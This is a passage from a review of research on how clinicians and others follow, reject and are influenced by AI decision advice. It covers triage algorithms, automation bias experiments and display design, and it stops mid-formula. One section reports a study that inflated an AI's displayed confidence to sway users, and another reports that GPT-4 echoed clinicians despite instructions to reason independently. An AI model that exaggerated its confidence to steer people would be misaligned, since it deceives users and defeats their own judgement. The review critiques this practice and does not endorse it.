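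Few supported autonomous prescribing. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them. For high-risk refills and all new prescriptions, support was 5% or less.

The survey then described a "calibrated" system that stops and sends the case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a threshold. When asked how much this would affect their willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67.4% of respondents chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without such a mechanism. Some of them may not permit it with one either, because the survey had no option for people who opposed AI prescribing in any form, and those people could truthfully choose the same answer.

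Respondents rated a calibrated system safer than one that never refers cases (3.71 out of 5, where 3 means no difference) and an uncalibrated system less safe (2.06). The definition they received didn't explain calibration, so some may have reacted mainly to the word. They disagreed about who should set the threshold, though only 5.3% chose the AI company.

Respondents also chose what the screen should show when an uncertain system refers a case to them. The table gives the two most relevant choices.

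| Why the system is unsure | Compare drug options | Show only the patient's data |
|---|---|---|
| Several drugs are defensible | 71.0% | 15.3% |
| Few similar patients in the training data | 36.9% | 46.9% |

This supports different displays for the two kinds of uncertainty, but there was no majority for withholding advice when the model lacked data.

The last questions described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug that the AI had prescribed. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the hospital, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5. The four scenarios differed in whether the AI was confident and whether it had referred the case to a clinician, who agreed with the prescription. Organisations received higher average ratings than individuals in every scenario, and the gap was smallest when an unsure AI had referred the case. But the average for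 individuals included the patient, whom respondents always rated lowest, so the gap doesn't show that respondents held the clinician less responsible than the organisations.

We can't tell from stated views how clinicians would behave with a real system, or which display would lead to better treatment. Nearly half the respondents wanted only the patient's data when the model lacked experience, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed more treatments when the AI withheld its predictions. LaRocco and colleagues also acknowledge that strong feelings about the topic probably made the answers more negative.

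### Designing advice around who will follow it

When choosing what to recommend, a system can take into account that a person may ignore its advice. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) model a yes-or-no decision such as hiring. The algorithm can recommend hiring, recommend not hiring, or make no recommendation. The manager either follows a recommendation or does what they would have done without one. The main assumption is that a recommendation never pushes anyone toward the opposite choice.

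Under this model, advice to hire matters only for applicants the manager would otherwise reject but will hire if advised to. The algorithm should give this advice if hiring is better on average among those applicants. A standard predictive model uses the average over all applicants, which can lead to the opposite advice.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in an online game with 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Participants also knew that all engineers were good hires and could see how the algorithm assigned its recommendations.

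| Algorithm | A | B and C | D | E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Triage | Reject | – | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |
| Complementary triage | Reject | – | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |

Participants made better decisions with the complementary algorithm, although its advice was less accurate. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 72% of the time with it and 76% of the time with the predictive algorithm. Type E applicants explain this result. Three of the five were good, so the predictive algorithm recommended hiring all five. But two of the good ones were engineers, whom most participants would hire anyway. Only one of the other three was good, so "reject" was more useful advice for the applicants participants needed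 help with.

Complementary triage would have been best for a perfectly rational user, with only one mistake in 25 decisions. Real participants did no better with it than with the simpler complementary algorithm, probably because they chose poorly when it gave no advice. The game was also much easier to design for than a real workplace, because the researchers knew what participants knew and which applicants were good.

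Without that knowledge, a designer can start from past decisions that people made unaided. Suppose wrongly hiring and wrongly rejecting are equally bad, and people are κ times as likely to comply when their own choice would have been wrong as when it would have been right. To guarantee an improvement, McLaughlin and Spiess's rule recommends the opposite of a person's own choice when the share of mistakes is at least 1 / (1 + κ). If compliance is unrelated to mistakes (κ = 1), this cut-off is 50%. If people are three times as likely to comply when they are wrong, it falls to 25%, so the system can advise more often. If they are half as likely, it rises to 67%, and the system should withhold more. The guarantee also holds only if people who get no advice decide at least as well as before, which Jabbour and colleagues' results give reason to doubt.

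Partial compliance matters even more when treatment takes several steps. In an invented example, one treatment scores 100 if the patient returns for a test the next day and 0 otherwise, while a simpler treatment always scores 85. If 80% of patients return, the first treatment averages 80, so the system should recommend the simpler one. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, prove that advice designed on the assumption that everyone will follow it can be arbitrarily worse than current practice, even when deviations are rare. If missing the test scored −10,000, a 1% chance of missing it would bring the first treatment's average down to −1.

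### Whether such advice is honest

Advice that designers choose for its effect can mislead people. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) modelled how people respond to advice, then raised the AI's displayed confidence. Participants did tasks such as identifying a painting's period or a city from a photograph. The exaggerated figures made their final answers more accurate on nearly all four tasks. In a follow-up on two tasks in Britain, accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points. The advice was more accurate than the participants' own first answers, so pushing them towards it usually helped. The researchers acknowledge that "the AI can mislead the user" and do not propose the method for practical use.

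Exaggeration also prevents people from applying their own thresholds. If a system displays 95% when the true figure is 80%, a doctor who follows the 87% rule will accept advice that they should have referred to a senior. Doctors who notice the exaggeration may start to discount every figure, and the benefit would disappear. The study didn't follow participants long enough to show whether this happens.

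The complementary algorithm's advice to reject type E applicants was not deceptive in the same way, because participants could see how the algorithm worked. It would have been deceptive if the screen had said that these applicants were probably bad, since most were good. A useful test is whether the advice would still work if people knew how the designers had chosen it. Recommending the simpler treatment passes this test if the system explains that the other treatment works better, but only for patients who return the next day. A patient who is sure to return can then choose the better treatment.

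## How people follow and reject the advice

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described three ways the use of automation goes wrong. People misuse automation when they rely on it too much, for example by no longer monitoring it. They disuse it when they neglect automation that could help them. Designers and managers abuse it when they automate a task without considering how that will affect people's performance, which can lead to both misuse and disuse.

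False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the problem is. Suppose a warning system catches 90% of resistant infections and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If 10% of patients have a resistant infection, 1,000 patients produce 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones. On a ward where only 1% have one, the same system produces 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones per 1,000 patients, and the doctors will probably learn to ignore it.

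According to Lee and See, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to reliance if time and effort allow. They also distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how precisely trust changes with what the machine can do. If a doctor accepts about the right share of a system's advice, but accepts good and bad advice equally often, the doctor's trust has no resolution. Experimenters therefore need to report how often people reject bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

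### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people often chose a human forecaster over an algorithm after seeing the algorithm perform, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence faster in the algorithm than in the human when both made the same mistake. By contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people generally favoured an algorithm's judgement over another person's.

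These findings conflict less than their names suggest. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. So people may prefer an algorithm's judgement to a stranger's, but not to their own, and not after seeing the algorithm fail. These studies would predict aversion in a doctor on the ward, who has expertise and an opinion and will eventually see advice turn out badly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly.

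*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people prefer AI when they see it as more capable than humans and don't think the task needs personalisation, and prefer humans otherwise. MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales and estimating a painting's age as examples of tasks where people prefer AI. The average effect was 0.27 standard deviations in favour of AI when both conditions held and 0.50 against it when they didn't. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.27 means that a random person's rating of AI would be higher than another person's rating of a human about 58% of the time. Both preferences are therefore weak enough that many people will not share them. The support for the theory is somewhat indirect, because coders rather than participants rated how capable AI would seem in each study and how much personalisation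 the task would need.

Attitudes may also be changing. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations). They argue that this resistance depends on context, changes quickly, and often results from how researchers study it.

The meta-analysis suggests that doctors would resist AI advice on treatment, since most people think treatment needs to fit the patient. Yet in some experiments, doctors followed wrong advice surprisingly often. One explanation is that the two kinds of study measure different things. Someone who would rather consult a colleague may still accept an AI's answer when it is the only advice on the screen.

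People may also give advice the wrong weight when they have information the system lacks. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which decision-makers with private information weighed AI advice naively. A doctor who knows that a patient has just returned from a region where resistant bacteria are common should give the system's 10% estimate much less weight than usual.

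### Two experiments with wrong medical advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice while disregarding information that contradicts it. Qazi and colleagues looked for it in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary references and advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half were offered the model's original advice, and the other half were offered advice in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice.

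Physicians who had the original advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who had the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the second group still diagnosed about 62% of those cases correctly.

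Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any inaccurate information would have this effect. This is a good objection, because the trial had no group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group that worked without advice, so part of the 14-point difference may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. A physician who expects a model to be right most of the time can reasonably give its answer some weight, but half of the cases in this group contained a planted error. The trial is weak evidence that people treat machines differently from other sources, but better evidence that a 20-hour course doesn't fully protect physicians from a model's mistakes, which matters most to a hospital about to install one.

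Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, found that doctors were much better at resisting bad advice. The team put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, first alone and then after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had invented all six recommendations, two of which were unsafe. The doctors then reported whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

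Across the 228 trials, physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the dose. Asking for help would probably have led to the dose being stopped too, though nobody in the simulation gave a second opinion.

The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the results.

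| Feature | Qazi and colleagues | Festor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Written diagnostic reasoning | Doses of two drugs |
| Errors | Significant mistakes in the reasoning | Extreme overdoses or underdoses |
| When doctors saw the advice | While working on the case | After choosing their own doses |
| Time | 75 minutes for six cases | No limit, about 7 minutes per case |
| Main measure | Quality of the doctor's reasoning | Whether the doctor would stop the advice |

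The most important difference is probably how obvious the errors were. In one unsafe scenario, the system recommended a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. A physician can reject that without knowing the ideal dose. A mistaken diagnosis with a fluent argument is harder to spot, because the reader has to check it against the details of the case. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using only extreme doses may have exaggerated how often physicians would stop unsafe advice.

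Physicians could refuse to let a machine give an unsafe dose and still move their own dose towards it. The researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original and recommended doses each physician closed, and this share didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, although unsafe recommendations also tended to be further from what physicians had chosen. Physicians who were influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion. The study had only 38 participants, so it can't establish that safe and unsafe advice were equally influential, but it shows that the 83% figure overstates how well physicians resisted unsafe advice.

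The 29% rate of stopping safe recommendations would matter more on a real ward, where most advice should be safe. At the simulation's rates, if a system made 1,000 recommendations and 10 were unsafe, physicians would stop about 8 of the unsafe ones and 287 of the safe ones. Stopping safe advice isn't always a mistake, since nobody knows the best doses for sepsis and the physicians' own first choices varied widely. But a system can't do much good if its users reject so much of its advice, and the extra requests for help would take up senior staff's time.

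In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the nurse also made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. That is too few to estimate how often this would happen, but it shows that other people on a ward can also affect whether a doctor follows a machine's advice.

### When trust and choices differ

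Surveys of trust are a poor guide to how people will act on advice. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians in intensive and emergency care. For stable patients, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations, but only 44% said so for critically ill ones. The survey didn't involve treating patients, so it doesn't show whether clinicians would follow less advice when the stakes are higher.

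One of the six studies reviewed by Fike and colleagues suggests that people's trust in AI and their reliance on it may not change equally. In that study, raising the risk lowered people's stated trust in AI relative to their trust in human advice, but changed their actual reliance less. Reliance also fell less than trust in the review's only study with deliberate AI errors. The evidence base is small, and it is hard to say that reliance fell "less" than trust because a point on a questionnaire and a percentage of accepted recommendations have no common unit.

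Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured trust and choices in the same people. They recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel, which relied on self-reported occupations. Each participant read 21 short cases with an AI recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and answered three questions about their trust in it before learning whether it was right. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong.

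Participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones on a scale from 1 to 7, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the correct recommendations, or 13% excluding decisions they failed to make in time, which the researchers had counted as rejections. In total, they accepted 66% of the advice from a system that was right only 48% of the time, even though they received feedback after every case.

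Acceptance moved in the same direction as trust, falling from 84% for correct advice to 50% for wrong advice, so the results don't show that trust and reliance are unrelated. They do show that people can still accept a great deal of bad advice when average trust drops. The researchers didn't test whether the people who accepted a wrong recommendation were the ones who doubted it. Some may have accepted it with full confidence while others distrusted and rejected it, and the averages would look the same.

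Since participants never answered before seeing the advice, the study can't show how many would have made the same mistakes alone. Nurses also don't usually diagnose patients independently, so a hospital shouldn't expect doctors choosing antibiotics to accept wrong recommendations at the same 50% rate. The study's main lesson is the value of measuring what staff do with advice as well as how much they trust it. A hospital that asked only about trust would have seen that staff were more suspicious of the wrong recommendations, but could have missed that they accepted half of them.

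### Experience

Experience helps people catch mistakes, but it can also make them less willing to take good advice. A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows the first effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

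| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the advice was wrong. Like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the study compared good advice with bad advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping. The opening run of correct suggestions also gave radiologists a reason to trust the system, so some of them may have been sensible to follow it.

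Dermatologists in another experiment were much harder to persuade. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice. The dermatologists switched to the right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong and the AI was right, and to the wrong answer in 82 of the 569 cases (14%) where they were right and the AI was wrong. The net gain was 57 correct answers, or about one percentage point of accuracy. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

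These dermatologists kept their own answers 86% of the time when the AI was wrong, and kept their own wrong answers 90% of the time when it was right, so their trust had little resolution. They avoided most of the harm from bad advice by ignoring nearly all advice, which also lost them most of the benefit of good advice.

Experience doesn't always involve this trade-off. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, an index of how far the AI misled people fell from 1.4 among medical students to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of experience. An index of how far people stuck to their own wrong answers despite correct advice also fell, from 1.1 to 0.68. These doctors seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad. The two studies' results may differ because primary care doctors are less sure when diagnosing ear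 infections than dermatologists are when diagnosing skin lesions, but neither study tested this.

Junior doctors may compensate for inexperience by asking for help. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, juniors requested a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. Juniors stopped unsafe recommendations or asked for a second opinion on them 94% of the time, about as often as seniors (91%). This protection depends on a senior doctor being available, so it may fail at night or when the ward is busy.

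### Time pressure and workload

Time pressure can raise or lower reliance on automation. Checking a recommendation takes effort, so a busy doctor may accept it without reading it. But Lee and See point out that operators sometimes lack the time to engage automation that they trust and intend to use. Parasuraman and Riley warn that workload, trust and risk interact, and that individuals differ so much that it is hard to predict whether any one person will use automation.

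Recent medical experiments provide little evidence about the effect of time pressure. Choudhury and colleagues gave half of their participants 45 seconds per case and the rest no limit, and the two groups accepted wrong advice almost equally often (51% and 49%). But the groups also saw different cases, so differences in difficulty could have hidden an effect of the time limit. Participants ran out of time on 50 decisions, which on a ward would mean delayed treatment. The physicians in Festor and colleagues' study stopped 83% of unsafe doses, but they had no time limit and no other patients to attend to, so that rate may not hold during a busy night shift.

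### After the first error

Dietvorst and colleagues' finding implies that one visible mistake can put people off a good system. On a ward, doctors could soon see what looks like a mistake. If a doctor follows advice to give the standard drug to ten patients, each with a 10% chance of a resistant infection, there is a 65% chance that at least one infection will be resistant and the advice will appear to have failed, even if the probabilities were perfectly calibrated and the advice was right each time.

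Other studies have found that people react too slowly to an AI's mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions". The researchers had not told participants whether the AI had been tested, and they suspect that many assumed it had been and that it made no errors. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could compare a forecast with what happened. Medical outcomes are harder to interpret because a patient may recover despite bad advice or deteriorate despite good advice, so a doctor who starts out trusting the system can explain away most of its failures.

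In both of Choudhury and colleagues' series, the first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. In one series, average trust fell from 5.4 on the fourth case to 3.6 on the fifth. Participants gave the fifth rating before they learned that the recommendation was wrong, so they must have been reacting to the recommendation or the case itself. Researchers could easily misread the drop as a reaction to learning of the error. Over the remaining cases, trust declined in one series and held steady in the other. When correct advice returned at the seventeenth case, 53 of the 68 participants accepted it, so a long run of mistakes had not led most of them to reject all advice.

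### Fear of blame for overruling the system

A doctor may follow advice without believing it, because a mistake feels worse after overruling the system than after following it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this as an extra penalty that the decision-maker bears for wrongly overruling a recommendation. The penalty could come from an audit or a public backlash. It could also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and the recommendation may set the point from which they measure a loss.

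In the simplest version, a person chooses between a cautious action and a risky one. The cautious action loses c₁ if it proves unnecessary, and the risky action loses c₂ if the bad outcome occurs. Someone who cares only about these losses should take the cautious action when the probability of the bad outcome exceeds

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If the system has recommended caution, and overruling it wrongly brings an extra personal loss of Δ, the threshold falls to

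c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

On the ward, the strong drug is the cautious action and the standard drug is the risky one. Giving the strong drug to a patient without a resistant infection loses 17.8 points on average, and giving the standard drug to a patient with one loses 55. The first formula gives the familiar threshold of 24%. Suppose the system recommends the strong drug, and a doctor who overruled it and missed a resistant infection would feel an extra loss of 50 points. That doctor's threshold falls to 14.5%.

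After considering the system's advice and everything else, a doctor might put a patient's chance of resistance at 20%. The standard drug then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 55 = 11 points and the strong drug 0.8 × 17.8 = 14.2, so the standard drug is better for the patient. But fear of blame raises the standard drug's expected loss for the doctor to 0.2 × 105 = 21, so the doctor gives the strong drug. The patient is about 3 points worse off on average, and the doctor's own knowledge has no effect on the treatment.

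The same can happen in reverse if a doctor fears criticism for giving a strong antibiotic against advice. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for both cases, and in each, people follow the recommendation too often. In medicine, the fear of missing a serious infection is probably stronger than the fear of overtreating a mild one, so doctors would usually be too cautious.

The model doesn't measure how large Δ is in practice. McLaughlin and Spiess cite research by Albright showing that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions, which is consistent with the model. But a judge or doctor who follows cautious advice may think the system has noticed something they missed. A hospital could separate the two explanations by showing some doctors only the probability of resistance and others the same probability with a recommendation. If the doctors knew the recommendation followed directly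 from the probability, it would give them no new information about the patient, so any extra caution would have to come from something else, such as fear of blame.

One remedy is to recommend the cautious action less often, because each such recommendation has more influence than the system's designers intended. Another is to give no recommendation when the system is unsure, so the doctor can use private knowledge without overruling the system. But the model assumes that people correctly interpret the lack of a recommendation, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed more treatments when the system withheld its predictions.

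A hospital can also try to reduce the blame doctors face. If it reviews only the cases in which a doctor overruled the system and the patient did badly, doctors will learn that following the advice is safer for their careers. Reviewing a random sample of all decisions, and judging each by what the doctor knew at the time, would give them less reason to follow advice they think is wrong.

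## Showing the recommendation and its risk

How a screen presents advice affects whether people follow it. For the ward's system, the hospital has to decide whether to name a drug or only flag a risk, and whether to show this before or after the doctor makes a choice. It also has to decide how many options to show, how to express the chances, and whether to add an explanation.

### Naming an action or flagging a risk

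*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of wording on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or, if they thought the man might turn violent, call the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

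One group of participants received no AI advice. The others saw advice from either an unbiased model or one that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either prescriptive ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or descriptive ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The table shows how race and religion changed the odds that participants called the police. A value of 1 means no difference.

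| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four odds ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that they called the police for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. The effects of a recommendation and a flag differ most clearly for Muslim men. For African-American men, the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

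Flags protected people from the biased model partly because the flags had little influence on decisions. When the unbiased model recommended calling the police, non-experts' odds of doing so rose by a factor of 2.87. When it only flagged a risk of violence, the factor was 1.18, not significantly different from no effect. Clinicians made some use of the unbiased model's flags (1.57) and none of the biased model's (0.87). This could mean they noticed the bias, but the difference between those two figures is on the edge of statistical significance. The study also measured bias rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show how many good decisions would be lost by replacing recommendations with flags.

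*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit from recommendations. The researchers asked 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other trauma providers to decide whether injured children in 12 recorded cases needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical procedure. In three cases, participants had no AI. In another three, a display collected the vital signs and examination findings and highlighted anything abnormal. In the other six, the same display added risk levels and recommendations at the end, and three quarters of these recommendations were correct.

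| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the first of the three comparisons is statistically significant, so the experiment shows that the full display helped but not that the recommendation made the difference. Adding to the doubt, accuracy was also higher with the full display among final answers that participants chose while the case was still playing, before any recommendation appeared. Of these answers, 64% were correct with the full display, compared with 55% with information alone and 56% with no AI. Part of that gap arises because wrong answers that participants later corrected are not counted here, but chance may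 also have favoured the full display.

In chess, a computer's advice is almost always right. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players from 55 countries play full games with different kinds of help (*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, INSEAD Knowledge). At critical moments, an "action signal" showed the best move, while an "attention signal" showed only that the moment was important. Both kinds of help were better than none. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but players made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Attention signals improved the immediate move less, but they also improved later moves.

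The researchers attribute the later mistakes to reduced effort and a broken train of thought. Another possible cause is that the computer's move led to a position the player didn't understand, which would also explain the slower play. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the choice of best move is based on the assumption that the best follow-up will be played, which a human player may not find.

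The three experiments are compatible if naming an action mainly gives the advice more influence. Suppose a doctor and a system disagree about which of two treatments each of 100 patients needs, and naming the treatment persuades the doctor to switch in 20 more cases than a flag would. If the system is right in 70% of disagreements, about 14 of those switches are improvements and 6 are mistakes, for a net gain of 8 patients. If it is right in only 40%, there is a net loss of 4. Adam and colleagues designed their model to give biased advice. The trauma recommendations were right 75% of the time, compared with about 56% for providers without AI, and the chess computer was better than any of the players.

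A flag can still work well for someone who can find the right action once they know a decision matters. Expert chess players got over 70% as much benefit from flags as from recommended moves, and weaker players got less. Flags are also a better option when many decisions follow from the first. On the ward, the doctor orders one drug and reviews it two days later, so naming the drug makes sense if tests show that the system is usually right when it disagrees with doctors. Sepsis treatment is more like a chess game because doses change every few hours.

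### Before or after the doctor's own judgement

A display can require the doctor to choose a treatment before it shows the system's choice. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which is designed to make people think before they accept a system's advice. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, list three others from earlier research: showing the recommendation only on request, making the user wait 30 seconds for it, and showing an explanation without the recommendation.

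Because of anchoring, people who see the advice first tend to stay too close to it, and people who have already chosen tend to keep their choice. According to Le and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance, but it can take more time and lower users' trust. Radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing the AI's advice also made less use of it, even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

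The trauma experiment shows both effects, because many providers had answered before the recommendation appeared. They corrected a wrong answer after seeing a correct recommendation in only 15 of 66 cases, and abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong recommendation in 2 of 31. So they rarely followed bad advice, but they also ignored most of the advice that could have helped them. The dermatologists described earlier, who also answered first, kept their wrong answers even more often.

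Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose that making an initial judgement prevents 30% of both harmful and helpful switches. If the advice would otherwise produce 60 helpful switches and 20 harmful ones, the initial judgement would prevent 18 helpful switches and 6 harmful ones. The hospital should therefore show the advice immediately, unless the average harmful switch does more than three times as much harm as the average helpful switch does good.

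Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's recommendation first. In an emergency, requiring people to answer before they see the recommendation could delay treatment.

The order can also affect the AI's answers. Everett, Bunning and Chen, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 clinicians diagnosing cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with traditional resources. But when the AI answered second, it often repeated the clinician's ideas despite instructions to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that in a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's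 initial diagnoses matched the AI's in 48% of cases when the AI went second and 3% when it went first. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. A hospital that asks for the doctor's judgement first should keep it out of the model's input until the model has answered.

### One option or several

Most systems give one answer and then justify it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this "recommend and defend". In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the system leaves out unlikely options and shows evidence for and against each of the others, and the person decides. For a skin lesion, it might list melanoma and two other conditions, with the features of the image that support or contradict each one. Prediction sets, which helped people in some of the experiments described earlier, also show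 several options but give no evidence for them.

Le and colleagues measure evidence by how much a fact changes the odds of a hypothesis. The weight of evidence that a fact x gives to a hypothesis h is

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In the earlier group of 1,000 patients with a stated 10% chance of resistance, 60 of the 100 with resistant infections had recently been in a region with many resistant bacteria, compared with 140 of the other 900. Such travel is about 3.9 times as common among patients with resistant infections, and its weight is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.35. This evidence raises the odds of resistance from 1 to 9 to about 3 to 7, or from 10% to 30%. A doctor could see the weight beside the evidence for an ordinary infection and judge how much each fact should count.

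Le and colleagues tested the method with 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices but no prediction.

| Result | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every price |
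|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Compared with showing a prediction, showing evidence for every price reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points, but increased disagreement with right ones by about 7. It also gave the best Brier score and took no more time. But the model was wrong half the time, which made scepticism unusually valuable. If the same percentages held for a more accurate model, the losses would outweigh the gains once it was right more than about 76% of the time. The real limit would be lower, because people who reject a wrong price may still choose the other wrong one.

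*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement. Participants used 20 personal characteristics to estimate the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income. In the evaluative condition, they had to click a button to see the evidence for or against, and they seldom did. Le and colleagues had shown the evidence more readily, and for only six features. Busy doctors may not click either, so a hospital that wants them to consider evidence against the recommended drug should display it without requiring a click.

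Evidence without a recommendation can also slow people down. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants took 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, and 28.9 seconds when they received a simple recommendation. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the groups, including one with no AI.

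Recommendations did change the kind of mistakes people made. Benk and Miller measured each person's threshold for saying yes,

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)],

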